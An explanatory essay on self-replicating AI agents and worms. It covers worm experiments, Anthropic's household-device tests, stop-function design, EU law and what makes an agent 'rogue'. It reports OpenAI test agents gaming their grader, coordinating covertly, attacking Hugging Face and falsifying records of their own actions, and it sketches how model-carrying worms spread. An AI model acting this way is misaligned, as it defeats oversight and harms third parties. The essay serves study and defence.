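A worm also has to get into machines whose owners never agreed to host it. The website Live in the Future reports on tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, in which models tried to break into a remote computer and install a working copy. The best models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. The researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them deliberately weak targets with suitable graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 81 percent rate, presumably by installing an open model rather than itself, since Anthropic does not publish Opus 4.6's weights.

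In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, Windows computers and household devices. They had given every machine a weakness that is common in real company networks.

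On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. In one run it reached a seventh generation. When it captured a machine with a graphics processor, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to that machine. The worm had no central server to switch off, but a defender who found the few machines running the model could have left many other copies unable to plan.

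Guan and colleagues supported the model with software that divides the work into phases, records what it has learned and supplies technical guidance when needed. They argue that earlier studies dismissed small models because those models lacked knowledge, which such software can provide, and not because they reasoned too poorly. Because skilled people designed the worm, the result does not show that a small model would build one by itself.

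Nobody was defending the network, either. The researchers left out features for hiding the worm because those would have made it more useful to criminals without helping the researchers learn more about whether it could spread. A company's security staff might have noticed it on the first day.

### Anthropic's warning about household devices

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They expect this kind of AI worm to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Their evidence comes from separate experiments that used different models and equipment.

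| Experiment | Equipment | Model doing the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap devices | 15 real Android TV boxes | None, since people installed it | A model with 26 billion parameters ran very slowly |
| Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware | Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B, from Alibaba | It worked on eight of the nine |
| Spreading through a network | Eight cloud computers imitating Android devices | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | All eight machines in four trials, seven in the fifth |

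#### Fifteen television boxes

The boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model, a version of Google's Gemma 4. The researchers split it so that each box ran a few of its layers and passed the result to the next. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 300-token answer would take about 13 minutes.

Such boxes are plentiful and often insecure. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports the researchers' calculation for Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. In groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. But their combined computing power would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors, two and a half times the number needed to hold DeepSeek-R1. A criminal who wanted computing power would do better to rent it.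 The boxes are attractive mainly because they are spread across so many homes that no company or court could switch them all off.

#### What GLM-5.2 copied

In the network test, GLM-5.2 found the other machines, transferred the files and got Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, running on each one. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a television box and presumably ran somewhere else throughout the test. This was not self-replication under the Fudan group's definition, which requires a copy to have the same functions as the original. Shutting down the computers running GLM-5.2 would presumably have stopped the spread, because the small models that Anthropic tested could do individual steps but could not combine them.

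The machines also let anyone in without a password. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman therefore consider the results an upper bound. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, which had explicit instructions to spread. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate the claim in its headline.

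Kurtzer is right that no experiment showed a small model spreading through household devices on its own. The objection that the model was told to spread is weaker, since a criminal could give the same instruction. The missing password doesn't make the test irrelevant either, because some real devices are just as poorly protected and other studies had already tested breaking in. The experiment tested the next step, getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, which an ordinary worm never has to do.

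#### Notes for the next generation

Installing a model often fails because of missing software or incompatible parts. When an agent got stuck, the researchers started a new one and gave it earlier agents' notes on what they had tried. Without retraining, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. Letting Qwen consult Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, apparently because Qwen could not form useful questions.

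A worm that passed on such notes could improve as it spread. People could delete what it had learned only by removing every copy that held the notes.

Zhou and Freeman predict that models with at most 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A model of that size would still not fit in the 4 gigabytes of memory on one cheap box. Saxton let a model with one billion parameters control three devices from a small home computer with the same amount of memory, and the model soon reported switching on a garage light that did not exist. A worm on such devices would have to run its model across many of them, as in the experiment with 15 boxes, or rely on a few stronger machines, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

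### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. OpenAI had launched all of the agents, so they had not copied themselves. But the incident is the best evidence so far of how a large group of agents behaves when it acts outside its limits, and of what it takes to stop such a group.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events. Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, which was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

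OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. The rest happened within five days:

- **8 July:** An agent set up a message board in the evening. More than 50 agents joined within hours.
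- **9 and 10 July:** Agents divided into projects to deceive the program that graded them. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments.
- **11 July:** The attack on Hugging Face began. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the grading worked.
- **12 July:** Many of the agents' runs ended early in the day, and the attack wound down.
- **13 July:** Activity on the message board dropped sharply toward the end of the day.

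In total, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

#### Who stopped the agents

METR says it does not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. A large share of the agents in two groups stopped at the same time, although the groups had started at different times, which suggests a common cause. Someone at OpenAI may have intervened, or the runs may have reached a preset limit. METR's assignment did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies. Its timeline shows that most of the attack was over about a day after it began, and more than three days after the agents started communicating. It does not show whether anyone deliberately stopped the attack.

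OpenAI should have been able to halt the agents on its own. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release. No other company could have supplied that model, so the agents needed OpenAI's servers for every step. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but could not stop them from running.

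Noticing the agents was apparently harder. They studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. METR also mentions a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which it did not examine. If agents gain control of the systems that monitor and terminate them, a company's unilateral override may not work in practice.

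Ending one agent's run did not necessarily end its project. A newer agent with the same task succeeded the one that set up the board and took over the research its predecessor had left there. The group therefore had a kind of continuity without copying anything. The agents also shared a weakness, because their main board was in one software store that OpenAI controlled.

#### Breaking out and full escape

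Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. In October 2026 the researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished breaking out from full escape. In these terms, the agents broke out, because they crossed the boundaries of their test and reached another company's computers. A full escape would also require somewhere to keep running where OpenAI could not shut them off. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they had this or were trying to get it.

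The laboratory experiments tested different parts of an escape. The Fudan models could make an independent copy but did not have to break out of anything. The worm built by Guan and colleagues could break into new machines and run there without a company's help, but people had designed it to do so. No published case combines an unplanned breakout with an independent copy that lasted.

### How an AI worm differs from an ordinary one

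Engadget's feature on Anthropic's warning, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), describes the threat as less novel than it seems. Uncontrolled copying is as old as the Morris worm. Unlike earlier worms, an AI worm includes model weights, which make it easier to detect but harder to block.

| | Ordinary worm, such as WannaCry | Worm that carries an open model | Agent that copies only its small files |
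|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a copy | A few megabytes | Several gigabytes or more | Usually a few megabytes |
| Hardware | Almost any vulnerable computer | Some machines with a lot of memory, preferably with graphics processors | Almost any computer with an Internet connection |
| Company it depends on | None | None, if it keeps its own weights | The company that runs its model |
| After a patch | Cannot enter patched machines | May find another way in | May find another way in while the company serves it |

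A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression. That is roughly a thousand times the size of the WannaCry worm. According to Nolan, some of the largest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the same compression, 5 trillion parameters would take up 2.5 terabytes, and only a data center could run a model that large. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes the expert Watkins, who considers it infeasible for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention.

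This argument is much weaker for small models. Four gigabytes is about the size of a downloaded film, and few people monitor their home network. But internet providers might notice if a television box suddenly sent out gigabytes of data, since such boxes normally only receive it.

#### After a patch

Owners can stop an ordinary worm from spreading by repairing the few weaknesses it uses. The worm built by Guan and colleagues examined each machine and chose how to attack it, so repairing one weakness closed only one route. It also used public warnings to exploit three flaws published in 2026, after its model's training had ended.

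WannaCry's victims had two months to install Microsoft's update. A worm that exploits a flaw within days of a public warning would leave most organizations too little time. Publishing a repair would still protect those who install it at once, but the worm could use it to work out how to attack everyone else. Owners can reduce this risk without knowing the particular flaw. Strong passwords and networks divided into sections that cannot freely reach each other, for example, limit what the worm can do after it gets in.

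### The race between copying and takedown

According to Qu and colleagues, a self-copying agent persists when it makes copies faster than people remove them. A simple model of population growth makes this condition precise.

Suppose every copy makes *c* new copies per day on average, and people remove each copy at an average rate of *r* per day. If a line of copies starts with *N*₀ members, the expected number after *t* days is

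*N*₀ × exp((*c* − *r*) × *t*).

Starting with 10 copies, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, the expected number doubles about once a week and reaches 10 × exp(3), or about 200, after 30 days.

A rate of 0.5 does not require a very capable model. A copy that makes five attempts a day and succeeds at one in ten would reach it. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, growth from one copy to about 21 in seven days, with nobody removing any, corresponds to a steady rate of 0.44.

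#### Why a growing line can still die out

The expected number is an average over many possible outcomes. While there are only a few copies, people may happen to remove all of them before they multiply.

Let *q* be the chance that the line descending from a single copy eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to that copy is either its removal, with probability *r* / (*c* + *r*), or a successful act of copying, with probability *c* / (*c* + *r*). After copying there are two lines, and both have to die out. Therefore

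*q* = *r* / (*c* + *r*) + *q*² × *c* / (*c* + *r*).

If *c* is larger than *r*, the relevant solution is *q* = *r* / *c*. Here *q* is 0.8, so a single copy's line would probably die out. The probability that ten independent lines all die out is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If *r* is at least as large as *c*, then *q* = 1 and the line almost surely dies out, however many copies it starts with.

| Starting with 10 copies, each making 0.5 per day | 0.4 removals per copy per day | 0.6 removals per copy per day |
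|---|---|---|
| Expected number after 30 days | About 200 | 0.5 |
| Chance that none are left after 30 days | 10% | 92% |
| Chance that the line eventually dies out | 11% | Practically 100% |

A modest increase in removals is therefore enough to turn growth into decline, and slowing the copying works just as well. Epidemiologists express the same condition as a *reproduction number*, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. Here it is *c* / *r*, which is 1.25 in the first column and 0.83 in the second. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman recommend keeping this number below 1 and cite Britain's ban on weak default passwords in household devices as one way to do so.

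The table also shows the value of acting early. If the line dies out, it almost always does so within the first month. Once it reaches 50 copies, its chance of dying out under the same conditions falls to about one in 70,000.

At a removal rate of 0.4 per day, the average copy lasts only two and a half days. Real rates may be far lower. The campaign against PlugX cleaned perhaps a tenth of the infected machines in several months, a rate of about 0.001 per day. Rates also change as a worm spreads. If defenders can clean at most 40 machines a day, the removal rate is 0.4 when there are 100 copies but only 0.04 when there are 1,000. But the worm's copying also slows as it runs out of machines it can enter.

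#### One block that reaches every copy

The calculation assumes that people remove each copy independently, as when owners notice a problem and clean their own computers. At 0.4 removals per copy per day, each copy has about a one-in-three chance of removal on a given day. With 200 copies, the chance that all of them disappear on the same day is effectively zero, so large numbers seem to protect the line from dying out.

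Copies of the same program tend to share their weaknesses, and making more copies adds no protection when a single event can remove them all. Registering a single domain stopped most copies of WannaCry, and a model company can cut off every agent that uses its model.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone finds and applies such a block, in addition to the ordinary removals. The line then has at most a 2.6 percent chance (0.99³⁶⁵) of surviving a year, no matter how quickly it multiplies. The earlier calculation, which assumed independent removals, gave it an 89 percent chance of surviving forever.

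A patch usually does less than this, because it keeps the worm out of repaired machines but doesn't remove the copies already running. In the model, it lowers *c* and leaves *r* unchanged. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could download its weights from a public website each time rather than carry them. If the website removed the file and the worm had no other source, *c* would fall to zero. The last of 200 copies would then disappear after about 15 days on average at 0.4 removals per copy per day, but would take years to disappear at PlugX's removal rate.

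A block that misses a few copies may only delay their spread. If it removes 99 percent of 200 copies, the remaining two have a 36 percent chance of starting another lasting line at the original rates, and would need about 46 days on average to return to 200. The remaining copies may also have survived because the block does not work on them, in which case using it again would achieve nothing.

An adaptive worm weakens the defenders' advantage because its copies enter different machines in different ways, so no single patch covers them all. The copies may still run the same model, and a flaw in that model could give defenders one way to disrupt every copy. Even a successful block would not take the model out of circulation, because anyone can download an open model again. Whoever launched the worm could start over with a version that the block does not affect.

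## Rules and designs that keep a way to stop

To block every copy of a worm, people have to find a weakness that its author left in. A legislature can instead require developers to include a way to stop their programs. The European Union did so in 2023 for one narrow class of smart contracts and is now considering whether to repeal the rule.

### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, mostly governs access to data from connected products such as cars and household appliances. Article 36 sets requirements for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. The rules have applied since 12 September 2025.

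One requirement is "safe termination and interruption". There must be a mechanism to end the execution of transactions, and the contract must include functions that can "reset or instruct the contract to stop or interrupt the operation". The contract must also resist errors and manipulation, control access, match the terms of the agreement, and make it possible to archive its code and records if it has to end. The vendor assesses the contract against these requirements and issues a declaration of conformity, which makes the vendor responsible for meeting them.

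The rule applies to vendors of applications that use smart contracts or, if there is no vendor, to people who deploy such contracts professionally for others. Companies that write them only for internal use are exempt. Costanza, Tornado Cash and The DAO fall outside the rule because none carries out a data-sharing agreement.

The law's preamble adds that stopping a contract implies mutual consent by the parties to the agreement. This is closer to a collective override than to an off switch that one company controls. Article 36 does not specify who should control the stop function, or what happens if one party wants to stop the contract and the other refuses.

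#### The conflict with immutable contracts

While the law was still a draft, CoinDesk's *EU Smart Contract Regulations Included in Council's Data Act Draft* (2023) reported fears that most smart contracts could not comply. Organizations linked to several blockchains, including Polygon and Cardano, signed an open letter against the rules. Critics argued that a permissionless blockchain has no central actor to carry out the requirements (CoinDesk, 2023). The European Commission replied that the law would not eliminate existing contracts and should cause vendors few problems in practice.

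A developer can write a stop function into a new contract on a permissionless blockchain, and the validators will execute it like any other function. The critics' objection applies only to contracts that are already immutable, because nobody can add a stop function to them, and to developers who want to promise users that nobody will ever interfere.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, kept the deletion. It gives four reasons: the EU has no harmonized standards for these contracts, terms such as "robustness" lack clear definitions, the conformity assessment is ambiguous, and a termination mechanism may be incompatible with immutable public blockchains. Only the last reason is an objection to stop functions, and the EU could address the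 others by clarifying the rule.

Article 36 remains in force for now because its deletion is not yet law. National governments agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations between the institutions have to wait until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in its update *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was divided.

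#### What the AI Act means by "recall"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The definition covers systems that the provider has made available to *deployers*, the people and organizations that use them.

Disabling a system's use is similar to halting it, and returning it to the provider is similar to retrieving it. But a measure can meet the legal definition of a recall without achieving either, because the definition depends on what the measure aims to do. Even if the provider gets the system back, copies can remain elsewhere.

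The definition also assumes that the provider can still reach the system or instruct its users. If the provider has thrown away the keys and nobody else operates the agent, a regulator can order a recall but the provider cannot carry it out. If whoever launched the agent is anonymous, the regulator doesn't know whom to order.

### An agent with four dependencies

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Keisuke Suzuki of Hokkaido University lists everything his on-chain agent needs to keep running. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights that runs on a public test version of the Solana blockchain, where the currency has no value. A fixed formula turns the agent's private key into its weights, so nobody can substitute a different network under the same identity.

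In each cycle, a computer that Suzuki operates runs the network for one step and produces a mathematical proof that it used the right weights. A program on Solana checks the proof and the agent's signature, records the new state, and deducts 0.00001 SOL (Solana's currency) from the agent's account. If the account holds 0.01 SOL or less, the program rejects the step. In the longest run with this charge, the balance fell from 0.012 to 0.01032 SOL over 168 cycles, leaving enough for about 32 more. Suzuki also drained a second agent's account below the minimum and confirmed that the program blocked it from continuing.

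On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the programs on Solana. He can still stop the agent, because it depends on him in other ways.

| What the agent needs | Who controls it now | Extension that would remove this control |
|---|---|---|
| A working blockchain | Solana's validators | None |
| A balance above the minimum | Whoever funds the account | Letting the agent earn and spend money |
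| A computer that produces the proofs | Suzuki | Sealing the private key in an enclave, or splitting it among several computers |
| Signed data about its surroundings in every cycle | Suzuki, who holds the only approved signing key | A committee of signers |

The test network's operator can also reset the whole network, which would not be possible on the main version of Solana.

Cutting off funding is the weakest of Suzuki's ways to stop the agent. He can stop adding money to its account, but anyone else can add more, and he warns that a third party could keep a malicious agent running this way. Money leaves the account only through the charge for each cycle, so no one can withdraw it, not even Suzuki, who has the agent's private key.

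The signing key gives Suzuki the most lasting control. The program accepts only data signed with one key, fixed when the agent is registered, and has no procedure for replacing it. If he destroyed every copy of that key, the agent could never take another step.

#### Extensions that are riskier together

Suzuki plans or discusses each extension for a sensible reason. For example, an enclave would protect the agent's key from theft, and a committee would make its data more trustworthy. He also describes how an agent could use its own key to derive one for a child agent. He warns that an agent with all of these extensions would fund and copy itself, and that no single operator could halt it. The dependencies therefore matter for safety, even though they look like a prototype's limitations. He wants any system that combines the extensions to have its own safety analysis.

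The warning is sound, but an enclave would remove less control than the warning implies, because whoever runs the machine can still turn it off. Removing that ability would require splitting the key among computers with different owners. Enough of those owners could still stop the agent by jointly refusing to take part.

### Voting to pause

Suzuki has proposed a *vote-to-pause* safeguard but has not built it. The future committee that signs the agent's data could also suspend a flagged agent if enough members voted to do so. He considers this a prerequisite for letting such agents earn money and reproduce.

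The committee could probably stop an agent without a formal vote if enough members withheld the signatures it needs in every cycle. A vote would make the decision explicit and show who was responsible for it. Suzuki's outline does not specify who may flag an agent, how many votes a pause requires or how the pause ends.

Someone could bribe or pressure committee members to pause a harmless agent or to leave a dangerous one running. Suzuki suggests that members put up a deposit and lose it if they sign contradictory statements. He acknowledges that this deters only faults that others can prove. If the whole committee signs the same false data, nothing on the blockchain contradicts it. A bad vote on whether to pause an agent would be equally hard to punish.

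The mechanism also has to cover an agent's descendants. In the current design, whoever registers an agent chooses the key that signs its data, and the program only requires that key to be different from the agent's own. A parent agent could therefore put its child outside the committee's control by registering it with a different signer. A new program could accept only signers from the committee, but Suzuki cannot add that rule to the programs he has already frozen.

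### Caps, breakers, expiry dates and shared keys

Developers also have simpler ways to limit an agent or keep it stoppable.

| Design | Who can trigger it | How someone could abuse it | How a launcher could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Nobody has to, since it applies to every payment | Steal the key that raises the cap | Keep the money in an ordinary account |
| Circuit breaker | Anyone whose actions cross the threshold | Cross it deliberately to freeze other people's money | Set no threshold |
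| Expiry date | Nobody has to, unless someone can renew it | Demand payment for a renewal | Set no date |
| Shared keys | A set number of holders | Steal, buy or compel enough keys | Give the admin role to an address that no one controls |

A spending cap slows losses without stopping the agent, much like Costanza's restriction to four actions. Suppose a contract lets an agent spend 10 percent of its remaining fund each day. An attacker who takes over the agent and spends the maximum every day would drain 52 percent of the fund in a week (1 − 0.9⁷). The cap gives people time to respond, but this helps only if someone is watching and can intervene.

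A **circuit breaker** stops a system automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. A contract could stop all withdrawals if more than a fifth of its money left within an hour. It would react faster than the staff of Cetus, who paused their contracts only after the thief had taken the money. But an attacker could trip the breaker by depositing a large sum and withdrawing it, paying little more than the transaction fees. A patient thief could also avoid tripping it by staying just below the threshold. The designer also has to decide how the system restarts, because an automatic restart gives the attacker another chance and a manual one lets whoever controls it keep the system frozen.

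An agent with an **expiry date** stops unless somebody renews it, whereas one with only an off switch runs until somebody acts. The agent therefore stops even if its launcher loses the keys, loses interest or dies. If PlugX had needed a signed renewal every month, the abandoned copies would have stopped without help from Sekoia or the FBI. The agent must not be able to remove its own expiry date, as an automaton that can rewrite its code might. A smart contract that holds the agent's money can enforce the date more reliably because it goes by the blockchain's clock. The contract should still let people withdraw their deposits after the agent expires.

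Several people can hold keys to a stop function that works only if enough of them sign. Suppose there are five holders, each with an 80 percent chance of responding within an hour, and a thief has a 5 percent chance of obtaining any particular key within a year.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders respond within an hour | Chance that a thief obtains enough keys within a year |
|---|---|---|
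| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | Almost zero |

The calculation that makes requiring three signatures look like a good compromise assumes that the key holders are independent. Nine keys controlled the funds of Ronin, a blockchain built for a video game, and a single company held four of them. In March 2022, hackers obtained five of the nine keys and stole around $600 million.

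A designer can set different requirements for different powers. Any one of five key holders might be able to pause the agent for a day, while extending the pause would take three signatures and changing the agent's code would take all five. Limiting how often each holder can pause the agent would keep one person from renewing the pause every day.

#### A launcher who leaves them out

All these designs work only if the person launching the agent wants a limit. Someone who doesn't can copy the agent and delete the limit. US law may even give them a reason to, since *Van Loon* puts immutable contracts beyond the reach of some sanctions. Vendors face penalties under Article 36, but those penalties are little deterrent to an anonymous launcher who has no business to lose and never planned to sell anything in Europe.

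Validators could in principle refuse to publish contracts without a stop function. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program's stop function will always work, so validators would have to accept only contracts built from approved templates. The blockchain would then no longer be permissionless, and people launching agents could use another blockchain.

Hosts, model companies and stablecoin issuers can limit an agent without its launcher's cooperation. A stablecoin issuer, for instance, can freeze an agent's money even if the launcher set no spending cap. Each limit works only while the agent needs the company that imposes it.

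### The builders' reply

Allen and colleagues describe crypto as partly a cultural movement, whose values include resilience through decentralization and not relying on trusted third parties. People who hold these values often object that any stop function is also a point of attack or censorship. A thief can steal the key that controls it, and a government can order the key's holder to stop a lawful program.

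Suzuki's system has a small example of the first problem. Someone who copies a valid registration proof can submit it before the agent's owner does and name their own key as the approved signer. The owner's registration then fails. The attacker can keep the agent from starting, but can't act as the agent or take its money. Suzuki could fix this in a new version by requiring the agent's signature at registration.

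The danger of a stolen key depends on what the key can do. A key that can replace an agent's code could give a thief all the agent's money. A key that can only pause the agent for a day, while depositors remain free to withdraw, is worth much less, though an extortionist or a competitor might still want it.

Censorship is harder to design against. If the holders of a stop key are publicly known, a court can order them to use it. Choosing holders in several countries makes such an order harder to enforce, but it also slows the holders down when they have a good reason to stop the agent.

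Leaving out a stop function does not guarantee that an agent is unstoppable. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Costanza has no off switch, but Google could end it with a firmware update. With a published stop function, users at least know who can stop the agent and under what conditions.

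## Is being beyond recall what makes an agent rogue?

A law that requires a stop function treats the lack of one as a danger. A stronger claim is that an agent nobody can stop is already rogue, whatever it does. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An agent outside human control is rogue.
2. People control an agent only if somebody can halt or retrieve it.
3. If an agent is unrecallable, nobody can halt or retrieve it.

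It follows that every unrecallable agent is rogue. The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that *only* agents beyond recall are rogue, and people often use the word for agents that somebody could have stopped. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which two models tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source project. The testers could presumably have ended the runs, and OpenAI could presumably have halted the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls that attack the clearest warning shot so far, but he cites an article whose headline denied that the models had gone rogue.

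### An agent that does what its maker wanted

"Rogue" usually describes someone who breaks the rules of the people they answer to. A trader who makes bets his bank has forbidden is rogue, even though the bank can still fire him. By that standard, an agent that does exactly what its maker wants is not rogue, even if its maker cannot stop it.

The *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* is a design project in which people draft a will for an AI agent that would act for them after their death and that no custodian could override. The agents exist only as drafts and simulations. In one harmless example, a participant wanted an agent to go on retouching their social media photos forever. If somebody built that agent, it might be unstoppable, but it would still be doing what the participant asked.

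A defender of the first premise can reply that an agent's obedience to its maker doesn't protect anyone else. Suppose the maker instructs an agent to defraud pensioners and then destroys the only key that could stop it. The agent obeys perfectly, but its victims are no better off than if it had defrauded them against its maker's orders.

Researchers disagree about whether loss of control includes cases that a person causes deliberately. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, exclude deliberate misuse because the AI is then a tool and the threat comes from a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes agents that undermine human control because someone designed or instructed them to. It suggests that such a person might act out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI.

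Treating the agent as a tool makes most sense while someone can still control it. After the launcher destroys the key, police can arrest the launcher without ending the fraud. The launcher may also change their mind, so an agent that still follows its 2026 instructions in 2046 may be doing something the launcher no longer wants.

The first premise is therefore true if "rogue" means answerable to nobody, but false if it means disobedient. Most people will take the word to mean disobedient, which is a good reason not to use it for an agent that is only answerable to nobody. Calling the fraudulent agent rogue also shifts the blame from whoever launched it to the software.

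### Control without an off switch

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must require some action, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. Under this definition, people can control something indirectly, through constraints and incentives, even if they can't switch it off.

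Suppose nobody can stop an agent, but it will expire in a year and until then can spend up to $1,000 a day, only on planting trees. It would be odd to call this agent outside human control, because its launcher decided in advance what it would do, how long it would run and that it could waste at most $365,000. People make similar decisions in the *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* interview, including how long their agent should run, what it must never do and what may end it. Restricting Costanza to four actions is also a way of controlling it in advance.

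People can also influence an agent after launch. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) compares this to controlling an invasive species that nobody can eradicate. Websites can stop listing the agent, stablecoin issuers can freeze its money, and data services can refuse to supply it. These steps may not stop the agent, but each limits what it can do.

The defender's best reply is that limits set beforehand cover only the harms that someone foresaw. Suppose an agent is cataloging a museum's photographs when its launcher loses the only key that can stop it. It seems wrong to say that the agent went rogue overnight, since nothing about it has changed. But if it starts deleting photographs a week later, the launcher can't stop it.

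Chin and colleagues' account partly supports this reply. They hold that control requires being able to change goals as well as set them. Whoever launched the museum agent can decide that the cataloging should stop, but the agent will carry on. Outside influence may not be enough for control either, because it has to achieve the goal reliably. For example, freezing an agent's stablecoin balance does not stop the agent if it has already moved its money into ether.

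Being able to stop an agent does not guarantee control, either. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. Someone with a working off switch still lacks the first part of that loop if they do not know what the agent is doing. OpenAI was apparently in this position in July 2026, when its agents exchanged messages for more than three days before the attack on Hugging Face wound down.

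The second premise is therefore too strong. Being able to stop an agent or take it back is one part of control, and it matters most when the agent does something nobody planned for.

### How many people does it take?

The third premise looks true by definition, but "nobody" can mean no single party or no possible group.

If "beyond recall" means that no single party can shut down the whole system, many ordinary systems qualify. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much common governance their agents have. When one organization runs every agent, it has "unilateral reach" over the whole system. When several organizations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, each of them loses that reach. On the open Internet, no central authority governs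 the agents. If lacking a single controller were enough to make a system rogue, two companies would create a rogue system by letting their purchasing agents bargain in a shared marketplace, even though each company could still switch off its own agent.

An agent can be beyond recall without being rogue. If "beyond recall" means that no possible group of people could stop something or bring it back, almost nothing on Earth qualifies, because everyone acting together could switch off every computer. A space probe whose radio receiver has failed is a rare case that does qualify, but nobody would call it rogue for continuing to take measurements.

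A useful meaning lies somewhere in between and has to refer to groups that could realistically act. Two thought experiments show how hard those groups are to identify.

Suppose an agent's off switch is split among ten people, each holding one part, and works only with all ten parts. If each person has a 95 percent chance of being reachable on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of reaching everyone that day is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). The group can therefore still stop the agent, though not reliably. But if the ten don't know who the others are, nobody can assemble the parts, even though they all still exist.

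The switch also gets less reliable over time. If each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of losing their part, the chance that all ten parts still exist after a decade is about 13 percent. Once someone throws away an old laptop with the only copy of one part, the last way to override the agent is gone. The other nine holders may not find out for years, and the agent's behavior does not change.

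Suppose people can halt an agent only by shutting down a network with 5 million users, and each day without the network costs those users an average of $20 each, or $100 million in total. The network's operators would not shut it down to stop the agent from stealing $10,000 a day, but they probably would if it were about to cause billions of dollars in damage. Whether the agent can be recalled therefore depends in practice on how much damage it threatens to do. A thief could exploit this by keeping the damage below the cost of a shutdown. The shutdown would also have to last until the operators found a way to remove the agent, or the agent would resume when the network did.

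The third premise therefore needs a group, a budget and a deadline before anyone can judge whether it is true of a particular agent.

### Published weights

Open-weight models are a hard case because nobody can recall all the copies, but someone can stop each running copy. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people download OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If Hugging Face removed the file, the model would be harder to get, but nobody could reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

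A developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use, limit how fast people use it, ban a customer, update its safeguards or discontinue it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over each downloaded copy. Someone else can then remove the safeguards, build the model into an agent and pass it on without telling the developer.

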